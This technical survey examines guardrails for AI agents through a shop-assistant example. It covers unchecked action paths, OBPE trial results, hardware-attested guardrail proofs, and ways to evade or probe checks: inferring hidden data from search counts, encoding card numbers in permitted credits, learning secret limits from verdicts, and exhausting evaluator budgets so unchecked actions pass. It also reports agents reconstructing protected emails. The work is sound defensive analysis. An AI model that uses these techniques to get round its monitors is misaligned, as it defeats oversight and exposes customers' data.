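Many chatbots stream their replies, showing each word as the model produces it. If the shop's evaluator waits for the complete reply, the customer has read it before the verdict arrives. Scanning the text as it streams may also be too slow. The evaluator can't recognise a 16-digit card number until the last digit, when the other 15 are already on the screen. The last digit is normally a check digit that anyone can calculate from the rest, so the customer can work out the whole number.

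The shop can solve this by always holding back the latest 15 characters, so that none of the number has gone out when the 16th digit arrives. Rules about meaning need a longer delay. For example, "We'll refund your $240" is an unapproved promise unless the sentence continues "if a supervisor agrees", so the evaluator may need the whole reply before releasing any of it. OBPE's released version handles only complete responses, and Millstone and colleagues leave streamed responses to a separate check.

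### Which actions guardrails check

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how many of an agent's actions a guardrail checks. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calls to remote tools, programs the agent starts, direct network connections and scheduled jobs. They worked out which of these paths a guardrail could check from each of several positions. In this table, "kernel" means the core of the operating system.

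| Position of the guardrail | Paths it can check, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | Full content of each tool call |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, with direct network connections blocked | 3 | Full content of each tool call |
| Permission system of the software that runs the agent | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths and network addresses, but not which tool the agent called |

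These counts exclude paths where the answer depends on how the system is configured. Five of the 15 paths, including scheduled jobs, bypass every position above the kernel. Adding gateways or permission checks would therefore not catch the midnight refunds.

To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran real guardrail products on a fixed script of 15 actions, with no language model involved. They compared each guardrail's log with the record from a separate sensor in the kernel, which tracked what the machine did. Each guardrail first had to refuse a forbidden action to show that it was working.

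A gateway and the agent software's permission system together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials, all took effect unchecked. A kernel-level product checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, although a guardrail in that position could in principle have covered the tool calls too. The two setups together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

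The script used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis. "Checked" means only that an action went through a point where the guardrail could judge it, and the verdict could still be wrong.

The shop can protect its money without monitoring every path. If only the enforcement point holds the credentials for the payment service, a midnight job can contact the service but can't issue a refund. OBPE keeps credentials from the agent in this way. Card numbers need wider protection because, once the assistant has read them, they can leak through any unchecked network connection.

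A tool can also do more than its call describes. *AgentKernel* notes that a malicious tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then start other programs or open files outside its declared scope. *AgentKernel* therefore turns each verdict into a list of permitted system calls (requests to the operating system), which the kernel enforces on the tool and every program the tool starts.

### What OBPE's trials measured

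The shop can't work out how much harm a guardrail prevents or how much useful work it blocks just from knowing which actions it checks. Millstone and colleagues measured both in 3,621 trials of OBPE with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The 71 tasks involved records in mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work requests. In the main comparison, the agents had the same prompt, which included six rules on handling data, and worked either through OBPE or directly with the mock services.

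A trial failed if its execution trace showed that protected data reached the agent, the agent's answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change took effect. The failure rate fell from 57.6% without OBPE to 0.2% with it. The researchers' main estimate of the reduction is smaller, at 41.2 percentage points, because it gives each group of related tasks equal weight.

The rules in the prompt had much less effect. Without OBPE, adding them reduced exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the agent in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%, so the agents were mostly withholding information they had already read.

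OBPE also prevented most failures when another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker that rephrased its requests after each reply. Failures occurred in 173 of 231 completed runs without OBPE and in two of 227 with it. The attacker didn't know the policy and didn't probe the code that translates calls, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

In tests with Sonnet, when a second language model reviewed each of the agent's messages but not its other actions, 58.6% of trials still failed, compared with none under OBPE. Part of this difference follows from the definition of failure, because a reviewer of messages can't prevent the agent from reading data or changing records. The shop would face the same limit, since blocking a reply doesn't reverse a refund.

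Agents finished fewer tasks with OBPE. According to the main judge, another language model, they did what the user asked in 79.1% of trials without OBPE and 60.9% with it, counting every trial equally. Much of the loss was deliberate, because the policy required OBPE to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and the agents completed none of those twelve. They completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which OBPE had to narrow the request or remove something from the response. They completed 90.0% of the five tasks that needed no intervention, but five tasks are too few to show how often OBPE would disrupt ordinary work.

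Many of the tasks that agents completed without OBPE involved a leak or a forbidden change. Millstone and colleagues therefore also counted safe and useful completions, in which the agent did the permitted work with the expected tools, avoided all three kinds of failure and disclosed no protected fact, even in different words. The rate of these completions rose from 22.0% without OBPE to 58.9% with it.

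The shop could see a similar pattern in ten tickets. Without a guardrail, the assistant resolves eight but exposes card numbers in six of them, leaving two good results. With a guardrail, it resolves six and exposes no card numbers, so all six are good results.

With each group of tasks weighted equally, the gain in safe and useful completions was 21.8 points according to the main judge and 19.1 according to a second. It is fairly certain that there was a gain, but its size is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the main judge's estimate runs from 9.5 to 35.2 points. The two judges also disagreed in about one trial in eight on whether the agent had done the task, and no person settled those cases.

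The mock services let the researchers see exactly what reached the agent and what changed, but they were simpler than real services, with no formatted text or complex nested records. The trials didn't cover features that exist only in Redpanda's production version, such as rules that add up past actions and the release of a held call after approval. They also don't show whether an agent could find a way around the proxy.

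### Proof for the user

The shop can inspect a guardrail that it runs itself, but its customers can't. If the shop advertises that a well-known public guardrail checks every reply, customers have to take its word for it. The shop could have changed the guardrail or switched it off to save money.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for users to verify such a claim while the operator's agent stays private. The system uses an enclave, a hardware-protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The enclave can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran. The system also uses hashes, short fingerprints of data that change if the data changes.

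1. The operator loads a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The hardware records a hash of this program, *m*.
2. The operator loads the private agent, which *m* doesn't cover. The wrapper intercepts everything that goes into or out of the agent, including tool calls, and applies the guardrail.
3. A user sends a message *x*, and the guarded agent produces a reply *r*. The wrapper calculates *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
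4. The hardware signs a document containing *m* and *d*, and the user receives it with the reply.

The user then checks that the signature traces back to the hardware platform's published key, that *m* matches the hash of the public program, and that *d* matches the hash of the message and the reply. *m* doesn't match if the operator has altered the guardrail, and *d* doesn't match if the operator has edited the reply afterwards. Jin and colleagues tried both kinds of tampering and also altered the signed document, and the checks caught all 210 attempts.

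In tests on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running in the enclave made replies and guardrail checks take 25% to 38% longer. In one test, the average reply took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Producing an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took about 5 milliseconds. Because the whole system had to fit in memory, the enclave needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, or about $140 a month instead of $8.

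### A valid proof with a harmful reply

Jin and colleagues stress that proving a guardrail ran does not prove that the response is safe. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content. An operator can therefore send a valid proof with a harmful reply that the guardrail missed. The guardrail also has to be public, so a dishonest operator can look for its weaknesses in private.

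The private agent might also bypass the guardrail without changing *m* if it could run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting operators add only prompts and other text that can't run as code.

In the experiments, all the language models, including Llama Guard, ran on outside services. The proof shows that the wrapper consulted such a service and how it used the answer, but the user still has to trust the service to run the right model.

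A demonstration on the messaging app Telegram proved even less, because its hash left out the user's message. A proof for the reply "yes, that's safe" would have matched no matter what the user had asked. The demonstration also turned off streaming to make the guardrail easier to run.

### KNOX's signed policy

A regulator may want to know which policy applied to a task and what the guardrail decided at each step. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a system for regulators who test AI models before release, while the developer keeps the weights secret.

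Before the agent starts, a planning model reads the user's request and writes an attested policy manifest. The manifest lists the tool calls the agent should make, in order, along with the applicable laws, the system calls the tools need, and the conditions for stopping. A signature ties the manifest to the request, so a regulator can detect whether anyone has substituted a looser policy.

For exact checks, a monitor allows a tool call *a* at step *j* only if

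Hash(*a*) = Hash(*e*ⱼ)

where *e*ⱼ is the call that the manifest lists for that step. Suppose the manifest for a pair of damaged boots says to read the order, refund $150 to the original card and write to the customer. If hidden text leads the agent to try a different card, the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the refund. The monitor also records every action and verdict in a chain of hashes. If someone removes or reorders an entry, the chain no longer matches the value that the hardware signed.

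| | Proof-of-Guardrail | KNOX |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the proof | A user of an online agent | One or more regulators |
| What the proof identifies | The guardrail program, the reply and normally the message | The policy for the task, each action and each verdict |
| What stays private | The operator's agent | The model's weights |
| What the user or regulator still has to judge | Whether the guardrail is good enough | Whether the planner wrote the right policy |

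As with any signed policy, the signature doesn't show that the manifest's rules are right. Duddu and colleagues assume that attackers can influence only the outside content that the agent reads, and therefore that the original request is clean. This assumption fails at the shop, as does *Progent*'s assumption of a benign user, because the request there is a customer's ticket.

In tests with three models, the exact checks made no mistakes. The language model that judged whether disclosures of personal data complied with European or US privacy law was less reliable. It blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the tested models but only 81.8% of those by the third.

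The monitor also can't detect system calls that a tool makes while it runs. In a test of 100 unauthorised actions, the monitor alone prevented 74%, and adding filters in the operating system prevented all of them. But the hardware's signature doesn't show that anyone installed those filters. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this but leave their proposed fix to future work. Until that fix is in place, the gap undermines their claim that a regulator could confirm afterwards that the kernel had kept an agent off the network.

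KNOX added less than 1% to running time. That excludes the overhead of running in an enclave, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7% from earlier benchmarks. The 25% to 38% for Proof-of-Guardrail includes that overhead, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### From trusting the operator to trusting the hardware

Both systems let users trust the operator less, but require them to trust the hardware. Users of Jin and colleagues' system rely on Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. KNOX users rely on Intel and NVIDIA. This helps a customer who has good reason to trust Amazon but no reason to trust an unfamiliar operator.

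*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of an attestation also depends on how current the user's reference values are. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in version 3 of a guardrail, and the shop keeps running it. The attestation will correctly identify version 3, and a customer whose list of approved hashes is out of date will accept it. Few customers will calculate these hashes themselves, so most will also have to trust whoever publishes the list.

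The hardware's protection can fail too. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that require physical access to the machine, although recent attacks of this kind have extracted secrets from enclaves through the computer's memory. An operator that owns its machines has this access, and if it extracted a signing key, it could produce a valid proof of a check that never ran. If the operator rents the machines from a cloud provider, it loses physical access, but the provider could carry out the same attack.

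## What verdicts, timing and filtered results can leak

Even a guardrail that checks every call and returns the right verdict reveals some information each time it answers. A customer who notes which refunds go straight through and which wait can work out the shop's $200 limit. An assistant that never receives a card number may still learn some of its digits by counting the orders that match a search. If the assistant has read the number, it can send it out in a form the rules allow, such as a series of small credits whose amounts encode the digits.

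The verdicts leak the policy, the counts leak protected data, and the credits leak a secret through the output. A defence against one of these leaks often does nothing about the others. *Data Security*, by Denning and Denning, makes a related distinction between three kinds of control. Access controls limit who may read data, flow controls limit where it may go afterwards, and inference controls stop people deducing secrets from the answers to permitted questions. Most guardrails concentrate on access, and few attempt to control inference.

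### Finding a hidden limit

A series of *k* yes-or-no verdicts has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes, so someone who sees only the verdicts can tell apart at most 2ᵏ possible policies, however they choose their requests.

Suppose the shop keeps its refund limit secret, and a customer knows only that it is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. The customer can find the limit with ten verdicts by starting at $500 and halving the remaining range each time. Nine verdicts wouldn't always be enough, because they distinguish at most 512 possibilities. Setting the limit to the cent hardly helps the shop, since the search would still take only 17 verdicts.

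Real probing is slower because the customer needs large enough orders and a supervisor sees every refund that the guardrail holds. How much a verdict reveals also depends on how the evaluator combines its checks. The shop's evaluator denies a refund to the wrong account whatever the amount, so such a request reveals nothing about the limit. If the evaluator checked the amount first and returned hold without checking the account, the customer could use such requests to search for the limit without ever completing a refund.

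A long list takes more verdicts to learn than a limit does. If the shop has flagged some of 100 addresses for fraud, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, so nobody can be sure of learning the whole list in fewer than 100 verdicts. But a fraudster probably only wants to know whether his own address is on the list, and a single verdict might tell him that.

A guardrail that can respond in more ways can leak information faster. Tallam adds six outcomes to allow and deny, including pausing an action and narrowing it. An observer who could distinguish all eight would learn as much from one response as from three yes-or-no verdicts. A changed output can reveal even more. If the guardrail reduced a $1,000 refund request to the largest amount it could allow without approval, that one response would reveal the limit.

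Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, report that they closely approximated the behaviour of deployed commercial guardrails from their responses.

### Absence and noninterference

A response can leak protected data without containing it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition of a system without such leaks. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

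They model a system as a machine that accepts commands and shows each user some output. Take any history of commands *w*, and let *p*(*w*) be the same history with the first group's commands deleted. The group is noninterfering with user *u* if, for every *w*,

output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *p*(*w*)

For example, suppose a file doesn't exist at the start and the commands that create or change it are noninterfering with *u*. The system must then always report to *u* that the file doesn't exist, even after someone has created it.

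For a guardrail it is easier to compare secrets than histories. Let *s* be the protected value, *x* everything else, and *Obs*(*s*, *x*) everything the observer sees. Noninterference then requires

*Obs*(*s*, *x*) = *Obs*(*s′*, *x*) for all *s*, *s′* and *x*

In other words, changing the secret changes nothing the observer sees.

When OBPE removes a field, Millstone and colleagues claim only that the value was absent from one response in one execution, which anyone can check by reading the response. This is weaker than noninterference, which also depends on what the response would have been if the secret had been different, so inspecting a single run cannot establish it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* likewise notes that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

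Suppose the guardrail removes card numbers from order records but lets the assistant search by any field. The assistant asks how many records match one particular order and have a card whose last four digits are below 5000. The answer is 1. No card number appears in the response, so the absence claim holds, but noninterference fails because a different card could have made the answer 0. Four digits have 10,000 possible values, so 14 such counts are enough to find them, by the same arithmetic as for the refund limit.

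Other features of a response can leak in the same way:

- **Errors.** "Not permitted" in place of "no such order" confirms that the order exists.
- **Ranking.** If the assistant can sort customers by a hidden field for total spending, their order shows who spends more.
- **Page size.** If a page normally holds ten records and arrives with seven while more pages follow, the guardrail has probably removed three.
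- **Timing.** Claude Code's auto mode reasons at length only about actions that its first stage flags, so a slow verdict may indicate a flagged action.

A proof of noninterference covers only what its model counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes all the information the system gives a user, and they don't try to describe what users learn by other means. A proof that leaves response times out of *Obs* therefore doesn't protect against someone who measures them.

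Full noninterference would also prevent the shop's Rule 3 from working. The rule compares the requested account with the one on the order, so its verdict has to depend on the order's account and tells the customer whether the two match. Lecture notes from Purdue University also suggest that noninterference may be too strong. Their example is an encrypted message, which changes with the secret even though a reader without the key may learn nothing useful from it. The shop has to decide which dependences it can accept, such as a verdict that reveals whether a card matches, and rule out the rest.

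### What OBPE's agents inferred

The guardrail prevented nearly all measured failures in OBPE's trials, but agents still inferred some protected information. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full set of controls, the agent's answer contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never received. The agents reconstructed the addresses from people's visible names and the organisation's usual format. Some did so while explaining why they wouldn't disclose the address.

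In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field with increasingly specific terms and reported how many records matched. It found two for "@partner", then one for "yara" and one for "singh". OBPE had removed the addresses from the responses, but the business software still matched the searches against them.

The automatic measure recorded no failure in this trial because no exact protected value reached the agent or appeared in its answer. One of the two language-model judges labeled the trial as disclosing a protected fact, while the other labeled it as revealing only that such data existed. An evaluation that checks only for exact values will miss leaks like this one.

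Strictly, only the counts show the difference between absence and noninterference, although Millstone and colleagues present the reconstructed addresses as an example of it. If Yara Singh's address changed while her name and the usual format stayed the same, the count for "yara" could change, but the agent would make the same guess and be wrong. A system could therefore satisfy noninterference and still have an agent that guesses addresses correctly. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach does not address this problem, the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information.

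Blocking correct guesses can make things worse. If the shop checked every reply against the customer's real address and blocked any match, a blocked reply would confirm the guess. To prevent guessing, the shop would have to hide the names or the address format, but a support assistant can hardly work without names.

OBPE's threat model excludes timing and probing to discover the policy, but not inference from permitted results. Leaks through the number of records that match a search are therefore in scope, but leaks through the time taken to count them are not.

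### Why minimum group sizes fail

Database researchers have also faced the counting problem. In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that refusing any count or total that covers too few records usually fails to solve it.

One of their examples is a database of 12 university employees that refuses any query matching fewer than two people or more than ten. Someone wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only woman among the computer science professors. They first ask for the total salary of all five women, which is $90,000, and then for the total of the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The database permits both queries, and the difference is Dodd's salary of $15,000.

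This version requires the questioner to know something about Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found a general method that uses one formula to answer any forbidden query, with no prior knowledge of anyone in the database. Almost all databases have such a formula, and it is usually easy to find. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making the records secure.

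The 1979 result assumes a questioner who can combine search conditions freely and data that doesn't change between searches. A support assistant with three fixed searches is much more restricted. But Millstone and colleagues list minimum group sizes among the possible defences against the count leak, and the 1979 result suggests that these would not be enough alone.

### Secrets in a permitted form

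Removing data from a response protects it only from an agent that hasn't already read it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how someone could run an untrusted program on confidential data without letting it pass that data to the program's owner, which he called the confinement problem. He also pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than poor work, because wrong answers leave evidence and a leak generally doesn't.

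Lampson divided the ways the program could leak data into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage includes files that the program writes and its owner later reads. A legitimate channel carries information that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for using the program, and the program can hide data in the amount billed. A covert channel is something nobody intended for communication. For instance, the program could encode a message by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program could read it from the changes in the computer's speed.

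The shop's assistant corresponds to the untrusted program, and a customer who has planted instructions in a ticket to its owner. Suppose the assistant may choose any goodwill credit from $0.00 to $9.99. Each amount can carry three digits. A card number has 15 digits before its check digit, which can be computed from them, so five credits can carry the whole number. Every credit complies with the policy, and a scan of the replies for card numbers finds nothing.

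Lampson observed that restricting the form of a bill could reduce this kind of leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The shop could similarly make the assistant choose its replies from eight fixed templates. Each reply would carry at most three bits, so sending the 15 digits would take at least 17 replies. Free text can carry far more, because the assistant can hide information in its choice of words.

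Lampson proposed closing a channel completely by masking it, which means that the person who runs the program determines everything that goes into the channel. He compared this to a purchase order, where the buyer states the price and the seller can refuse the job. In the shop, ordinary code could calculate the credit from the length of the delay, so the assistant couldn't choose the amount. The assistant could still leak a little information by deciding whether to offer a credit, unless code made that decision too.

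Covert channels take more resources to close. Lampson thought the system might have to slow the program down or create unnecessary disk activity, and he suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for people who could accept some leakage. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little effect on efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

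The shop can avoid much of this trouble by keeping secrets such as card numbers from the assistant, which can't encode data it has never received. Millstone and colleagues note that data can escape when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. A support assistant has to read strangers' tickets and answer them, so access to private data is the easiest of the three to remove.

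### The cost of uniform answers

OBPE gives the agent the same kind of opaque failure for every denial and a pending status for every held call, without naming the rule. This keeps the response text from revealing the policy, but the agent still learns that the guardrail denied or held the call.

The shop could also make successful responses look alike, with the same fields, page size and wording whether or not the guardrail has removed anything. But the assistant may then mistake a filtered result for a complete one. If the guardrail hides one of a customer's three orders, the assistant may tell the customer that the order doesn't exist. A warning that some records are missing would prevent this mistake but, as Millstone and colleagues point out, it would also reveal that protected data exists.

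Hiding timing differences means making every answer as slow as the slowest. If 95% of verdicts take 5 milliseconds and the rest take 400, making them all take 400 raises the average from about 25 milliseconds to 400. Random delays add less waiting time but hide less. Lampson noted that suitable encoding can get a message through a noisy channel reliably, however small the signal. Averaging repeated measurements has a similar effect. If random delays vary by about 500 milliseconds, the average of 400 measurements varies by only about 25. No practical delay can hide a hold, because a hold lasts until a supervisor answers.

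To reduce leaks through counts, a sensible start is to stop the assistant searching on fields it isn't allowed to read. The guardrail must still be able to filter on those fields, for example to return only one customer's orders, so Millstone and colleagues recommend distinguishing the policy's filters from the assistant's. Even then, the assistant could no longer find an order by the last four digits of a card, which is a common way for customers to identify a purchase.

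Limiting the number of searches can reduce the remaining leaks. If each search gives a yes-or-no answer, five searches can divide the 10,000 possible endings of a card number into at most 32 groups, which leaves more than 300 candidates on average. Enforcing the limit requires a record of past searches, and *Secure Databases* (1979) observed that even access controls that tracked where information came from kept no history of what they had already given out. Searches also have to be counted per protected record, because an attacker could otherwise open a new ticket and get five more, but an honest support team might then use up the limit on a difficult case.

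Another option for statistics is to add noise, which Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* discusses as a way to protect individuals while keeping group figures useful. Noise could suit a report on monthly refunds, but the assistant needs to know exactly how many coats a customer ordered. OBPE's released version includes neither query limits nor coarser counts, and Millstone and colleagues did not test any of the defences they suggest against the count leak.

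### Reasons for a denial

A person or agent that gets an unexplained denial can't tell whether to correct a mistake, ask for approval or give up, which is why auto mode explains its denials. But explanations can also help an attacker. "Refunds above $200 need approval" reveals in one reply a limit that could otherwise take ten verdicts to find.

Vague denials can also lead people to weaken the policy itself. Xu et al. (2017) found that system administrators fixing access problems often grant more access than is needed. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error, which Xu et al. attribute partly to inadequate feedback. At the shop, an engineer who can't see why the guardrail is blocking a legitimate refund might add permits until it goes through.

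*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) proposes a second policy, called a meta-policy, to control what explanations may reveal. Its system, Know, looks for ways the user could get access and uses cost functions to help choose useful feedback that the meta-policy permits. The shop's meta-policy might allow the guardrail to explain the approval limit and the matching-account rule, but not the signs of fraud it looks for.

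If a shop gives a reason for every ordinary denial but answers suspected fraud with only "we can't process this request", a fraudster can infer from the missing reason that the shop suspects fraud. To hide the difference, the shop would have to give some honest customers the same vague answer.

The shop can at least give different explanations to different people. The engineer and the supervisor can read the full reason in a log that the assistant can't read, while the customer gets a general answer and a way to reach a person. The shop might as well publish the refund limit, since customers can discover it in a few requests and honest ones benefit from knowing it.

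## Exhausting the guardrail's time and compute

An attacker who can't get a harmful output past the evaluator may still be able to keep the evaluator too busy to reach a verdict. Every output waits for a verdict, so if the evaluator stalls, the operator must either fail open and release unchecked outputs, which may include harmful ones, or fail closed and release nothing.

### Who bears the cost of a missing verdict

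If the shop fails open, the harm falls on the shop and the customers its rules protect. A $900 refund may go out without approval, or a card number may reach a stranger, and both are hard to undo. Failing open also gives the attacker a reason to stall the evaluator, because an unfinished check then has the same effect as an "allow".

If the shop fails closed, honest customers bear most of the harm. The customer whose coat never arrived waits longer for her $240, and another can't cancel an order before it ships. The attacker gets no money, though a rival or an extortionist might still want the disruption. A long stoppage also tempts staff to switch the guardrail off, which leaves every output unchecked.

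The shop can make different choices for different outputs. It can deny refunds that have no verdict, since a late refund is easier to put right than a stolen one. Instead of an unchecked reply, it can send a message that a person wrote in advance, such as "We've received your request and will answer within a day".

### How long a check can take

Developers can work out a rule evaluator's longest running time in advance. If the policy language has no loops, and outputs are limited to a set size, the running time is at most the number of rules times the running time of the slowest rule. Limits on slow rules stop a malicious policy author from exceeding that bound.

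AgentTrust (Yang, 2026) checks agents' tool calls against 170 rules and can also consult a language model. On 300 test actions, the median check took 1.72 milliseconds with rules alone and 1,461 milliseconds with the model added, about 850 times as long. Yang sets a target for the median speed of the core rules but none for the model. A median target doesn't limit the slowest checks, and some pattern-matching software becomes extremely slow on unusual text, so operators who need a guaranteed maximum time need software that provides one.

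How long a language model takes to reach a verdict depends heavily on how much it writes first, which varies with the input. The language-model evaluator in Parallax, Fokou's guardrail, took a median of 2.1 seconds and almost 5 seconds in the slowest cases. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text can multiply the tokens such an evaluator uses by 13 to 63.

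Limiting the length of the guardrail model's answer caps the time and compute spent generating it, but the model may reach the limit before it gives a verdict. The quick first stage of Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem by answering with a single token.

Developers can also reduce how much text a guardrail model has to read. AgentTrust can send its model only the new part of a long conversation, with a summary of the previous verdict. This reduced token use by 87% in simulated sessions, but it doesn't limit how much the model writes about the new part.

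### Ten evaluators and a growing queue

Suppose the shop runs ten copies of a language-model evaluator. Each handles one output at a time, a check takes 1 second, and five outputs arrive every second. The load is the share of the evaluators' capacity that this work needs:

load = arrivals per second × average seconds per check ÷ number of evaluators

Here it is 5 × 1 ÷ 10 = 50%.

If hostile text makes a tenth of the checks take 30 seconds, the average check takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 seconds, and the load rises to 5 × 3.9 ÷ 10 = 195%. Five outputs arrive each second, but the evaluators finish only about 2.6 checks, so the queue grows without limit. After ten minutes, about 1,460 outputs are waiting, and a customer who writes in then waits more than nine minutes for a reply. One slow check in 29 would bring the load to 100%.

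The shop could double its evaluators to 20, which would reduce the load to 97.5%. But the attacker could respond with more slow checks, and the shop would pay for the extra capacity.

A 5-second cap on each check works better. The average falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 seconds and the load to 70%, so the evaluators can keep up. However, a tenth of the outputs, or 1,800 an hour, now get no verdict. If the shop fails open, it releases all of them unchecked, including whatever the attacker wanted to get through. If it fails closed, it blocks all of them, including any legitimate ones that needed a long check.

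The cap has to stop the computation itself, because if the guardrail only stops waiting while the model keeps generating, the load stays at 195%. Retries can also undo the benefit. If the assistant resubmits each timed-out output once and it times out again, the load rises from 70% to 95%. With two such retries, it reaches 120% and the queue starts growing again.

A 5-second cap also fails if the attacker can slow down more than a quarter of the checks. To keep the load below 100% whatever text arrives, the cap has to satisfy

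cap < number of evaluators ÷ arrivals per second

For the shop, that means a cap of less than 2 seconds. Such a cap can be too short even for ordinary checks, since more than half of the checks by Parallax's language model took longer than that. The shop needs either more evaluators for the same traffic or a way to send them fewer outputs.

### Fallbacks in four designs

Four of the designs have a rule for what to do when normal evaluation fails or has gone on too long.

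| Design | What triggers the fallback | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Parallax, Fokou | The language model has used its daily budget, 100 calls by default | Cheaper checks decide |
| AgentTrust, Yang | The guardrail has an internal error, or its language model doesn't answer | The verdict is "review", and the action doesn't run |
| OBPE, Millstone and colleagues | The proxy can't identify the agent, load the policy or evaluate the call | The call goes no further |
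| Auto mode, Anthropic | The classifier has denied three actions in a row or 20 in a session | The agent stops and a person takes over, or the process ends |

In Parallax, the checks that take less compute are written rules and a small classifier. Fokou's threat model includes an attacker who deliberately uses up the budget and then submits a harmful action. In response, he says the system should remain safe without the language model.

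The budget limits what the shop spends, but an attacker who controlled the agent could use it up. At the median speed, the day's 100 checks take about three and a half minutes, and the attacker would then face only the cheaper checks until the budget renewed. The language model decided about a quarter of the attack cases in Fokou's tests. The cheaper checks might have stopped some of those attacks too, but he reports no test with the budget spent.

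Parallax's default settings make this fallback weaker. The small classifier raises too many false alarms on seven kinds of action, including sending email and deleting files, so the guardrail skips it and sends those actions to the language model. Once the budget is gone, only the written rules would check these actions, unless the guardrail brought the classifier back or denied them. Fokou doesn't specify which it does. Denying the actions, or asking a person, would be safer.

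Falling back also saves little time at present. The small classifier takes a median of 1.9 seconds, mostly because of how the program loads it, and Fokou expects to reduce this to under 50 milliseconds.

When AgentTrust's language model times out, the guardrail returns "review", which sends the action to a person or a second policy. An attacker therefore can't get an action to run by causing a timeout, but can still create work for the reviewer and delay legitimate actions. Yang describes five automated tests of this fallback. They remove the model's access key or break part of the guardrail, but none slows or overloads the model.

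The guardrail handles a gap in its rules differently from a failure. If an action matches no rule and no risk pattern, the default verdict is "allow", so an attacker who finds such a gap doesn't need to overload the guardrail. Operators can change this default to "review", but that causes more interruptions.

Operators under pressure may also switch the language model off to clear a queue. Yang's results suggest that this would let more dangerous actions through. A version of the guardrail that consulted the model on everything the rules didn't block missed one of the 129 dangerous actions in the test (0.8%), while the rules alone missed seven (5.4%). But the model also raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%, so switching it off would make the service faster and less irritating, and staff might be slow to switch it back on.

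**OBPE.** If every call has to go through the proxy, an attacker who makes it fail can only cause disruption. The proxy decides without a language model, so wordy or confusing text has less effect on its running time. Millstone and colleagues didn't measure how much delay the proxy adds, and their threat model neither covers nor excludes exhaustion.

Large responses could overload the proxy because it enforces its record limit only after the business software replies. If the software ignored the limit and returned a million orders, the assistant would receive only the permitted ten, but the proxy would have to handle them all.

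Calls that the policy holds for approval can also pile up. In the design, a held call is denied if nobody decides in time, and it can have only one final outcome, so a late approval can't reverse the denial. The released prototype doesn't record the expiry as final, so someone would have to clear out the old requests, though the shop's money would be safe.

Auto mode's limit on denials lets an attacker interrupt work easily. Planted text that provokes three blocked actions in a row can stop the session, leaving an unattended job unfinished. False alarms can also trigger the limit. At the measured rate of 0.4%, an agent taking only harmless actions would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 actions on average.

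This rule counts denials, so it doesn't apply when the classifier returns no verdict, and Anthropic's account of the design doesn't cover that case. The *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation covers a related case, in which a user has selected auto mode but it isn't available when a session starts. The session then starts in manual mode, where the user approves actions.

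### Separate capacity for each tenant

When several organisations share a guardrail, an attack on one can stall them all. Suppose ten shops share the ten evaluators equally, and all the 30-second checks come from one shop. All ten shops wait in the same queue, so they all face a load of 195%.

If each shop has its own evaluator instead, the nine shops that are not under attack stay at 50% load. The tenth shop's evaluator is still overloaded. Even with the 5-second cap, it can finish only one check every 5 seconds while a new output arrives every 2 seconds, a load of 250%.

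It also prevents the shops from sharing spare capacity. If one shop's traffic doubles during a sale, its own evaluator reaches 100%, whereas a shared pool would have gone from 50% to 55%. The company could lend idle evaluators to busy shops and take them back when their owners need them. With a 5-second cap, an owner would wait at most 5 seconds to get an evaluator back.

None of the four designs explicitly guarantees this kind of isolation. OBPE's threat model includes attacks that cross a boundary between tenants, but doesn't mention one tenant using up another's capacity. Parallax runs on its user's own computer, so other users don't compete for its budget. But the agent can hand tasks to helper agents, and all their actions go through the same guardrail. If they share one budget, a hijacked helper could use up the calls that the others need.

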